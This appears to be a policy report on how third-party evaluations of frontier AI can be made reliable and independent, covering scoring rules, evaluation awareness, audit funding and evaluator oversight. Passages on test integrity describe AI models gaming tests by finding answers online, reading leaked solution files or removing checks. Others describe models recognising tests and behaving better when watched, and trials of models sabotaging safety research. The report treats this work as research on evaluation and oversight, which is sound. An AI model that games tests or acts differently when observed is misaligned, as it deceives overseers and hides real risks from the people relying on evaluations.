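Results also depend on the setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that testing whole systems or groups of AI agents involves many more sources of variation than testing a model alone.

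The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, has worked on two parts of this problem. In its ARIA pilot, NIST examines language models in varied real-world conditions and combines expert judgements with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In a separate report, NIST used 22 models and three benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate a model's accuracy beyond the questions in a test. ExecutiveGov notes that this figure may differ from accuracy on the test. A regulator usually needs the broader figure because people will use the model for more than the test questions.

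### Elicitation and scoring rules

A model's score also depends on elicitation, or how evaluators draw out its abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026), which government institutes wrote for outside evaluators, gives the fullest official guidance on elicitation. The document warns against both putting too little effort into it and adjusting the instructions until they fit the test questions.

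To avoid that, the guidance recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. An evaluator explores with two to five questions, tunes its instructions and settings on roughly 70–80% of the total, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This makes the score fairer but less precise, because a 100-question benchmark leaves only 20 to 30 questions to calculate it from.

Small differences in instructions can affect how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier benchmarking project that had shown models worked examples before each question. The rankings hardly agreed on four benchmarks that accepted only exactly worded answers, with an average correlation of 0.25. On ten others, the average was 0.74. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both projects. Still, the disagreement was probably due to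 the format of the answers rather than how much the models knew.

The number of attempts can matter more. Suppose a model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each task in a hacking test, and the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once the score reaches 20%.

| Scoring rule | Score | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 5% | No |
| Solved in at least 3 of 5 attempts | 0.1% | No |
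| Solved at least once in 5 attempts | 23% | Yes |
| Solved at least once in 10 attempts | 40% | Yes |

The model is the same in every row, and an evaluator could honestly use any of the rules. Counting a single success is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked, while the average is appropriate when the attacker gets only one chance. A developer that chooses the rule, or pays for only one attempt per task, can therefore keep its model's score below the threshold without changing the model. An evaluator that runs short of time, as SecureBio did with an Astra model, may unintentionally have the same effect.

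The International Network advises evaluators to choose a scoring rule that fits the purpose of the test, such as worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It also points to work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which success rates on hacking tasks rose with larger budgets. A regulator could ask for results at several budgets, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising at the largest one.

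The scoring formula can reverse a ranking too. Suppose a model must pick out the unsafe cases among 100 records of AI agents at work, and 60 of them are unsafe. F1, a common formula, combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of warnings that are right. Labelling every record "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.75. A model that catches 36 of the 60 and raises only 4 false alarms gets 0.72, even though it labels 72 records correctly, compared with 60 for the blanket label. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that on R-Judge, a benchmark of this kind, labelling everything "unsafe" beat five of the models tested.

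### Leaked questions

A model may have seen the test questions during training. Suppose a model can answer half of all new questions in some field. If 40 of a test's 200 questions have leaked and the model has memorised the answers, it will score 60% instead of 50%.

Training a model on leaked test questions can help or hurt its developer, depending on the test. Leaked questions from a test of dangerous knowledge make the model look more dangerous, so the developer has a good reason to keep them out of its training data. But they make the model look safer if the test measures whether it refuses dangerous requests, so a regulator should worry most about leaks in tests of safeguards and good behaviour.

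Models can also get around a test while it is running. The International Network's examples include searching for the answers online, finding solution files left in the test environment, and removing a check that the model's code would otherwise fail. It recommends cutting off the internet where the task doesn't need it, reading the transcripts, and keeping questions or answers private.

### Models that recognise a test

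Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six models that anyone can download. They built a simple classifier from each model's internal activity and checked whether it could separate test questions from messages real people had sent to a chatbot. Given one of each at random, the classifier at each model's best layer would identify the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

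The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another AI model read 3,000 responses from each of the six and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal signal also poorly predicted which responses would contain a remark about being tested. An evaluator who searches transcripts for such remarks could therefore miss most of the awareness. However, the test questions differed from ordinary chat in subject and style, so the classifier may partly have detected those differences rather than awareness.

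A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning and saw its covert misbehaviour increase. Bharadwaj summarises work by Goodfire and UK AISI which found that this awareness makes models score as safer than they are. But when researchers added or removed similar remarks in the reasoning of eight downloadable models, the answers mostly changed very little. That may mean awareness is harmless, or that the models had already settled on an answer before they mentioned the test.

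Evaluators of frontier models have had to qualify their results. In 2025 Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, and that Apollo couldn't rule out that the model behaved better in tests than it would in real use. According to the news site Forkast, the figure was 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fall is only mildly reassuring, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

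More realistic tests help, but perhaps only for a while. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. In another round, UK AISI found that every model it tested could tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in that round. UK AISI called this encouraging but not enough to conclude that the models would never do so in real conditions.

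### What zero failures can prove

If an evaluator runs 300 trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. This assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance p of failing. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

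| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound, so the model's true failure rate may be far lower. But a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses, would get through 300 trials without a failure about 74% of the time. A regulator might accept that rate if each failure were an insulting reply, but 300 clean trials would be far too few if each failure gave useful help with a biological weapon.

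The calculation is also wrong if the trials are not independent. An evaluator might write 30 questions and reword each one ten times. If the model always treats the ten versions alike, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

The limit also doesn't hold if the trials don't resemble real use. Suppose all 300 trials are in English, where the model never fails, but a tenth of its real conversations are in other languages, where it fails 5% of the time. It will then fail about 5,000 times in a million conversations, and a million more trials in English would not reveal this. Similarly, if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a larger test of the same kind will only record more good behaviour.

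An evaluator with a stake in the result can also produce a clean one by blaming a failed trial on a software fault, discarding it and running it again. Sometimes this is right, because tests do contain faults. But one genuine failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6% and, more importantly, shows that the failure can happen. The report should therefore list every discarded trial and the reason for discarding it.

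### Published tests and secret tests

Compulsory testing makes these problems worse, because a company's right to release a product may depend on one score. If the regulator publishes the test, any developer can train a model on it. Companies have cheated on predictable official tests before. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

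If the regulator keeps the test secret, developers will find it harder to prepare for, but outsiders can't check it, so a flawed question or a marking error may go unnoticed for years. A developer that fails can reasonably ask to see the evidence, especially if it faces a fine, but showing it the questions would spoil them for the next test. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to find out if an evaluator chose easy questions for a client.

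One compromise is to publish the method and keep only the live questions secret, which would also reduce lock-in. If the regulator released questions as it retired them, outsiders could check the old ones while developers faced new ones. This requires a steady supply of questions of similar difficulty, which is expensive in fields such as hacking. Training on the released questions can still teach a model the test's format, so a small rise in scores after publication may not reflect greater ability.

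In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which addresses part of the problem by having a neutral body hold the questions. Outside organisations supply a task and unpublished data, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The data suppliers can check that the task makes sense, and developers can't train on the data.

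The programme began with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so a regulator can't learn much from them about catastrophic risk. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting scores to carry over to new data and tasks, and says that a report is not an endorsement. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, depending on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

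### Fixing the method in advance

Preregistration (registering a method in advance) would limit an evaluator's freedom to choose the version of a test that gives the preferred result. The International Network describes it as reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before the evaluator starts work on the model. The evaluator would fix the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the threshold and the permitted reasons for discarding a trial.

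In the hacking example above, the evaluator would have to choose between the 5% and the 40% before knowing that the choice mattered. If it filed the plan with the regulator, the regulator could compare it with the final report. The evaluator would still need room to follow up a surprise, since a rigid plan could force it to ignore the most worrying thing it saw. It could report any unplanned work in a separate, labelled section.

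A preregistered test can still measure the wrong thing. The French member of the network recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform and the results that would change it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A regulator could ask for both in every plan. A test does little for public safety if no plausible result would delay the release or lead to stronger safeguards.

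A second evaluator can then repeat the test to catch mistakes in running and marking it, but as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can give consistent scores while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover. A second team that wrote its own test of the same property would provide better evidence. If the two tests gave different results, the regulator would learn that the first result depended on the choice of test, though it might not know which result to believe.

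Kalkar and colleagues want research bodies to validate the test methods and to provide shared materials for replication. They cite US nuclear regulatory guidance, which calls for comparing a computer model's predictions with experimental data. Nobody can run such an experiment for an AI catastrophe, but a regulator could at least compare past test results with the smaller incidents that followed, and drop tests that failed to predict them.

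### Permission to say "insufficient evidence"

Evaluators sometimes cannot reach a conclusion. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* recounts that Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found the model too aware of being tested for its alignment to be assessed properly. Heidari and colleagues report that Apollo declined to issue an assessment. Declining was more useful to readers than a weak pass would have been, and Apollo could do so because no law required a verdict.

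A mandate that allowed only "adequate" or "inadequate" as results would push an uncertain evaluator towards the answer its client wanted. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that IVOs disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists for a question. A law could go further by making "insufficient evidence" a formal result and requiring the evaluator to give reasons and say what would settle the question.

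The law would also have to specify what happens when an evaluator finds the evidence insufficient. If the developer could release its model as if it had passed, it would have a reason to withhold access and cause that finding. If the finding always blocked release, evaluators would be under heavy pressure not to make it, and a developer might have to wait years for a test method that doesn't exist yet. A compromise would be to make the consequence depend on the cause. If the developer had withheld something, the regulator could treat the claim as unproven until the developer provided access. If no adequate test method existed, the regulator could allow a limited release with closer monitoring and set a date to reassess it.

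### Whether to wait for better methods

NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on AI testing avoids detailed methods because the field was developing too quickly to standardise them. It adds that evaluators can't assess some properties rigorously enough for high assurance. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

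The International Network's document lacks guidance that frontier AI laws need. It mainly covers automatically scored capability tests. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It covers AI agents only in part and does not explain how to interpret results. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents, but a legislature that wrote the current document into law would still lack a method for judging catastrophic risk.

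Mandating a test too soon could do lasting damage. Companies that have built their procedures around the test will resist changing it, and so will the evaluators who sell it. A pass could also reassure customers and courts more than the evidence justifies. Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluation will become a commodity, with quick checklists replacing careful science.

The argument for requiring tests now is that the methods may not improve without a mandate. Evaluators learn which tests work by using them on new models, and developers decide who gets access to those models. Required tests would also bring in money and create a record that researchers could compare with later incidents. Brundage and colleagues want audits to start at the level of current best practice while research continues on the higher levels of assurance. If regulators wait, developers will go on releasing models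 and judging them with the same immature tests.

Current tests are also good enough for some purposes. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that today's AI systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. A single confirmed failure can also be conclusive, even though 300 successes are not. If an evaluator gets a model to give dangerous instructions, it has shown that the safeguards can fail, even if its benchmark has weaknesses.

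Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the criteria that evaluators can already check from those that lack reliable methods, and adding duties as the methods develop. A law could start by requiring access for evaluators, a test plan registered in advance and publication of the results. It could also require developers to respond to any serious failure an evaluator finds. It could withhold legal benefits for passing until someone has shown that a pass predicts safety in use.

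## Taking choice and payment away from the developer

Even a good test can give a lenient result if the evaluator depends on the developer. The strongest evidence that a different arrangement can help comes from western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a new way of hiring pollution auditors for factories in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

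### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme in the state of Gujarat has made highly polluting plants hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can close a plant that breaks the limits and strike off an auditor who files a false report.

Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, even though the rules looked strict. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably skipped measurements and invented the results.

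The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Ordinary arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
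| Back-checks | None that the auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the back-checks |

Near the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the ordinary plants. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges' back-checks found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

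Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations at the plants they were randomly assigned to than at their other plants, so the improvement didn't come just from honest firms joining the new arrangement.

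The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. An honest report put those plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties, because the regulator usually reserved closure and disconnection for the worst violations.

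### Which change did the work

Every plant in the new scheme received all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool would still leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor if they made the choice themselves. A higher fee without back-checks would let an auditor keep the extra money and go on inventing results.

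There is limited evidence about the effects of two of the changes, pay for accuracy and back-checks. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at the ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised someone might check them there too.

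This experiment does not show that a central pool for AI evaluators would succeed if a legislature left out the back-checks. It also did not test whether a regulator can collect the money, because the researchers raised it themselves. The regulator was also unusually willing. It approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from one of the study's funders.

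### How testing AI differs

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms. Random assignment is much less useful when only two evaluators can test for a given risk, because the developer has an even chance of guessing which one it will get. Random back-checks would also be rare. If a regulator repeated each audit with a probability of 20%, and there were only six developers, each audited once a year, there would be a 26% chance of a year with no back-check. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit would work better.

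A bigger problem is that two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores for the same model by using different instructions or numbers of attempts, whereas two technicians who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. Paying evaluators for accuracy could therefore backfire. If the bonus depended on agreeing with a back-checker, an evaluator would do best to copy the back-checker's usual method, and might lose money for finding a danger everyone else had missed.

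Back-checkers in Gujarat could also arrive at a plant unannounced. An AI back-checker would need the developer to provide the same version of the model with the same safeguards switched off, so the developer would know about the check and could influence it.

An AI evaluator may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. They also warn that results could weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

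AI testing might also improve less than Gujarat's audits did, because it starts from a better position. Gujarat's auditors often did not do the work, whereas SecureBio and METR plainly do, and both have reported findings that developers would have preferred not to hear. But they mostly do this voluntarily and have reputations to build, and a mandate would bring in evaluators with less reputation at stake.

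### Who could choose and pay instead

An AI law could take the choice, the payment or both away from the developer in several ways.

| Design | Who collects the money | Who assigns the evaluator | Incentive that remains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | A fund administrator, from developers | The administrator | To please the administrator | Few evaluators to assign |
| "Skilled person" review | The regulator or the reviewer, from the firm | The regulator or the firm | To win other work from the firm | Often begins after something has gone wrong |
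| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, through premiums | The insurer | To win customers with low premiums | Losses too large or too rare to price |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator, from donors | Nobody; evaluator and developer must agree | To please donors and keep access | Nobody has to give |
| Government staff | The state, from taxes or fees | The state | To please politicians | Pay, skills and political pressure |

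### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Each leading company would pay in, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they put at about $10 million to $50 million. At those rates, six companies would raise $60 million to $300 million in total. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none stayed with one company too long.

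The Frontier Model Forum would launch the fund with money from its founding members. The plan does not depend on a law requiring companies to join, so a company that disliked its evaluator could stop paying. The formula also has a gap, because a developer that rents computing power has much less capital spending than one that builds data centres.

A company can make it harder for itself to withdraw funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of work by its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. But as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust. An evaluator funded this way would have less freedom as the money ran out.

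Kalkar and colleagues propose compulsory fees for developers. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees in advance, assign the evaluators and pay them. Developers and evaluators would have no role in governing the administrator, and a public body would approve its budget.

One proposed model for the fees is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator of auditors, which companies have to fund by law. This is a good precedent for collecting money but not for assigning evaluators, because those companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

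Under the proposal, evaluators would bid for work by submitting a test plan. A committee whose members served fixed terms would first check each evaluator's skills, security and staffing, then compare prices only among the bids that passed. It would also consider each evaluator's results in earlier quality reviews. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not choose the replacement.

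Unlike the lottery used in Gujarat, a committee can match a virology test to virologists and reward good work. But a committee also has discretion, which developers will try to influence. A reasonable compromise would be for the committee to decide which evaluators are qualified for each job and then choose among them at random.

The administrator would pay when the evaluator reached agreed stages, such as finishing data collection or submitting the final report, and would not need to see the findings. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bounty on failures would encourage them to exaggerate.

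An evaluator would still want its next assignment, so it would try to please the administrator instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the administrator wants accurate reports. If the administrator mostly wants reports on time and no complaints from large companies, evaluators will learn to avoid findings that cause delays or complaints. A fund also does not secure evaluators' access to the AI systems they test, which the law would have to guarantee separately.

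### A serious flaw a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Monday. Today, an evaluator discovers that the model gives dangerous laboratory advice when a user splits the question into innocent-looking parts.

An evaluator hired by the developer might find a flaw in a model and report it to the company's safety team, as it should. The team retrains the model and sends back a new version the day before the evaluator's contract ends. The evaluator repeats the questions that exposed the flaw, and the model refuses them all. This doesn't show whether the model has become safer or has only learned to refuse those questions. Finding out would take two more weeks, and the two sides are already discussing the next contract.

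The evaluator writes in its draft that it could not establish whether the problem was fixed. The developer suggests "identified and addressed before release" instead, which is also true in a sense, and the evaluator accepts the change. The developer then releases the model, and the regulator may never learn that the evaluator had any doubt.

Suppose the evaluator came from a pool like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose. It sends its finding to the developer and the body that oversees evaluators. The developer makes the same repair by Thursday, and the evaluator asks for two more weeks. The fund has a protected reserve for retesting, which the developer can't veto using. The developer can still argue about the wording, but it can't offer or withhold the next contract, so the evaluator has much less reason to drop its original sentence.

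The developer might still release the model on Monday, and a fund can't prevent that unless a law lets a regulator or court delay the release. But the officials would know about the doubt beforehand and could ask the developer why it would not wait.

The pool also has a drawback. A two-week delay could be very expensive for the developer, while an evaluator with a guaranteed fee loses nothing by raising a false alarm. The developer would need a quick way to appeal, and someone other than the evaluator would have to decide whether the extra tests justified the delay.

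### Anthropic's preference and its draft bill

Anthropic's long-term preference for pooled or government funding is partly in its own interest, because a compulsory pool would make its rivals pay too. Still, Anthropic is accepting the main objection to its own arrangement with Accenture.

In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relayed a Politico report that Anthropic was promoting a bill under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. The bill would still let developers pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

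The two positions are compatible, since no pool exists yet and evaluators need money in the meantime. But requiring every developer to join a pool would take a law, and a federal bill would be the obvious place for that requirement. If Congress passed the draft as Politico described it, the developer-pays model would become the national rule, and developers would have little reason to replace it later.

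### Reviews ordered by a regulator

British financial regulation separates the choice of reviewer from payment without using a fund. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, can require a firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person", often from an accounting or consulting firm. Kalkar and colleagues report that either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, and that the firm pays in both cases. If the firm appoints the reviewer, the FCA must approve its choice.

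The FCA doesn't need to keep specialists on staff for every problem, and the firm under review pays for the work. The reviewer may still hope to sell the firm other services, especially if the firm appointed it. The reviewer also wants more reviews from the FCA, which gives it a reason to be thorough and perhaps to find problems that justify a longer review.

An AI regulator could use this power after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. The regulator would choose the reviewers and the scope of the review. Unlike the outside investigators at OpenAI, the reviewers would not have to rely on the developer to invite them back.

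Such reviews are much less useful before anything has gone wrong. A regulator usually orders one because it already suspects a problem, but it may not learn enough about an unreleased model to suspect anything. Kalkar and colleagues note that a law would have to define when the regulator could demand a review. If the threshold is too high, the review will come after the harm, but if it is too low, a developer may face repeated reviews for no clear reason.

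### Compulsory insurance

Insurance and inspection have long been linked. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie recount that the association became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect cars, medical devices and much else.

Weil favours compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. Under such a scheme, an insurer could choose an evaluator or employ its own, and use the findings to set the premium.

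Suppose a policy covers the first $1 billion of damage, and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 2% a year. The insurer should expect to pay an average of $20 million a year. If a lenient evaluator persuades it that the chance is only 0.5%, it may charge $6 million and lose an average of $14 million a year. If an alarmist evaluator says 5%, the insurer will charge over $50 million and a better-informed rival will take the customer. Because the insurer loses money if the evaluator is wrong in either direction, it has a reason to pay for an accurate answer that a developer hiring its own evaluator does not have.

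This works only for losses that the insurer would have to pay. One model might have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and another a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. Under the same $1 billion policy, each would cost the insurer $10 million a year on average, so it has no reason to pay for a test that could tell them apart. Lawmakers could require more cover, but an insurer with $5 billion of capital can't lose more than $5 billion, so victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

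A lack of past claims makes the risk hard to price. Car insurers see thousands of accidents a year, so they can correct their estimates. If an AI disaster has a 1% chance each year, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one. At 3% a year, the chance is still 74%. A decade of experience would barely help an insurer choose between the two estimates, and the models would have changed completely in the meantime.

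An insurer that charged too little would look successful in the years before any claim arrived, because it would win customers and its managers would collect their bonuses. Competition could then push premiums down and make strict evaluators unpopular, much as payment by bond issuers made strict analysts unpopular at the rating agencies.

Insurers normally protect themselves by covering many unrelated risks, but a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie also think the systemic and global nature of AI risks makes insurance difficult, and they call for laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm. Without liability, an insurer has little to pay and so has little reason to investigate.

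Insurance suits smaller, more frequent harms, such as an AI agent leaking customers' data or damaging another company's systems. Insurers would build up a record of claims that they could compare with evaluators' reports. For catastrophic risk, insurance could provide additional money for victims and give insurers a reason to question the developer too, but it couldn't replace an independent test.

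### Donors

METR is funded by donations rather than fees from developers, but nobody assigns it companies to evaluate. It can therefore test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

Koivula and Tlaie argued in 2025 that philanthropy was too unpredictable and too small to support the field. The point about size looks weaker now, at least for METR, because donors committed more to METR in six months of 2026 than the proposed fund would raise from six companies at the lowest rate. The point about unpredictability still holds, because a law can't oblige foundations to give the way it can oblige developers to pay. Legally required testing that depended on donations could collapse if a large donor lost interest or a stock market crash shrank an endowment.

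Donors also influence what evaluators look for, even without giving instructions, because evaluators notice which proposals get money. A foundation that worries about human extinction will fund tests of whether models escape control, but may have no interest in whether models give bad advice about debt.

Another objection, this one of principle, is that charity should not have to pay for checking a risk that developers create and profit from. Kalkar and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that the companies should pay.

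Donations are more useful for work that no regulator has ordered, such as developing new tests or looking for risks that the law doesn't mention. Donors could also copy the Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees judge projects independently of the sponsors and of each other.

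### Government evaluators

A government could avoid commercial conflicts of interest by testing the models with its own staff. Officials can use classified information about weapons, which private evaluators may not be allowed to see. A law can also require developers to give officials access to their models.

Officials need people who can do the work. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. She adds that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. Private control of computing power matters less for testing than for training, because officials can run many tests on the developer's own machines. But they then have to trust the developer to keep the questions secret.

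Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a capable team. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation depends on voluntary agreements with developers and has no formal authorisation from Congress. A draft bill from June 2026 would have given it a legal basis and authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

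That would be a substantial budget for an evaluator, but it alone may not solve the hiring problem, because most US civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000, less than half of METR's top advertised salary. Congress has exempted some financial regulators from the normal pay scale and could do the same here. The government could also offer short terms of service, but an official who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason not to offend it.

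Political pressure can make a government evaluator too harsh or too lenient. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. It had already banned the company from the Pentagon in February, CNA reports. The suspension may have been sound, but a company in a dispute with the government has good reason to want someone else to judge its safety. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's interventions that summer excessive for the problems officials had found.

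By July the pressure was coming from the other side. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, David Sacks, who was still advising President Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI. An official testing an American model that month would have known that criticizing it in a report could look like helping China.

The administration was then considering an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Eastland and Cook write that the plan would have given technology companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. Such a body might have been steadier than a White House reacting to each new model, but it would have replaced some political influence with industry influence. Hatheway had made a similar objection in May to a proposed working group of officials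 and executives, arguing that a review is not independent if the companies being reviewed help design it.

Lawmakers can protect government evaluators more directly by appointing the head of the testing agency for a fixed term, setting its budget for several years and requiring it to publish its findings by a deadline, whether or not ministers like them. Fees from developers could cover the cost, as drug companies' fees have helped fund reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992. An agency that depends on such fees may give too much weight to the industry's deadlines, so lawmakers should set the amount by formula instead of negotiating it with the companies.

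The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, would combine this approach with developer liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported. That liability would give insurers and courts a reason to care about the evaluators' findings. Officials working inside the companies would face the same familiarity threat as private embedded evaluators.

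Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and the government would need that time to recruit. Placing a team of six at each White House Accord signatory would require 36 people, about a third as many as the UK institute has on its technical staff, so a government willing to pay them could hire that many.

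## Who checks the evaluators

Changing who chooses and pays an evaluator removes one reason for leniency, but the evaluator can still be careless or lack the necessary expertise. A supervisor can examine evaluators before they start, set rules for their conduct, inspect their work and penalize them for bad work. New York City and the EU both require outside audits of algorithms but left out large parts of this supervision.

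### Permission to work

Registration is the weakest entry check, since an official only records who the evaluator is. To grant a licence or designation, an official has to judge whether the applicant is fit for the work. Accreditation adds a published standard and, usually, repeat visits. The accrediting body need not be part of the government. Kalkar and colleagues cite the example of ABET, the American nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees through expert peer review.

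An entry check can expose an undisclosed owner or a team with no relevant experience, but it can't show how an evaluator will treat an important client two years later. The German company TÜV Rheinland was an officially approved notified body when it certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

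Kalkar and colleagues want each designation to cover a defined kind of work, so that an organisation approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to assess AI systems' hacking ability. Several specialists could apply together, with one of them accountable for the result.

### Proof of competence

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires impartiality, trained staff, suitable methods, good records and an estimate of measurement uncertainty. An accreditor applying it should catch an evaluator that can't explain its margin of error or say which version of a model it tested. But as Kalkar and colleagues note, skill in applying a method does not show that the method can support the claim. The standard can't establish, for example, whether a virology quiz predicts the risk of a biological weapon.

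ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify how companies manage AI. An auditor that meets it has shown that it can judge procedures. This helps prepare it for an Illinois audit, which compares a developer's conduct with its safety framework, but not for testing what a model can do.

A proficiency test checks an evaluator's performance directly. The organiser gives the evaluator a sample whose contents the organiser already knows, as forensic laboratories do with their analysts. For AI, the sample could be an older model with ten planted faults, and the evaluator would have to find at least eight to pass. An evaluator with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would pass about 5% of the time.

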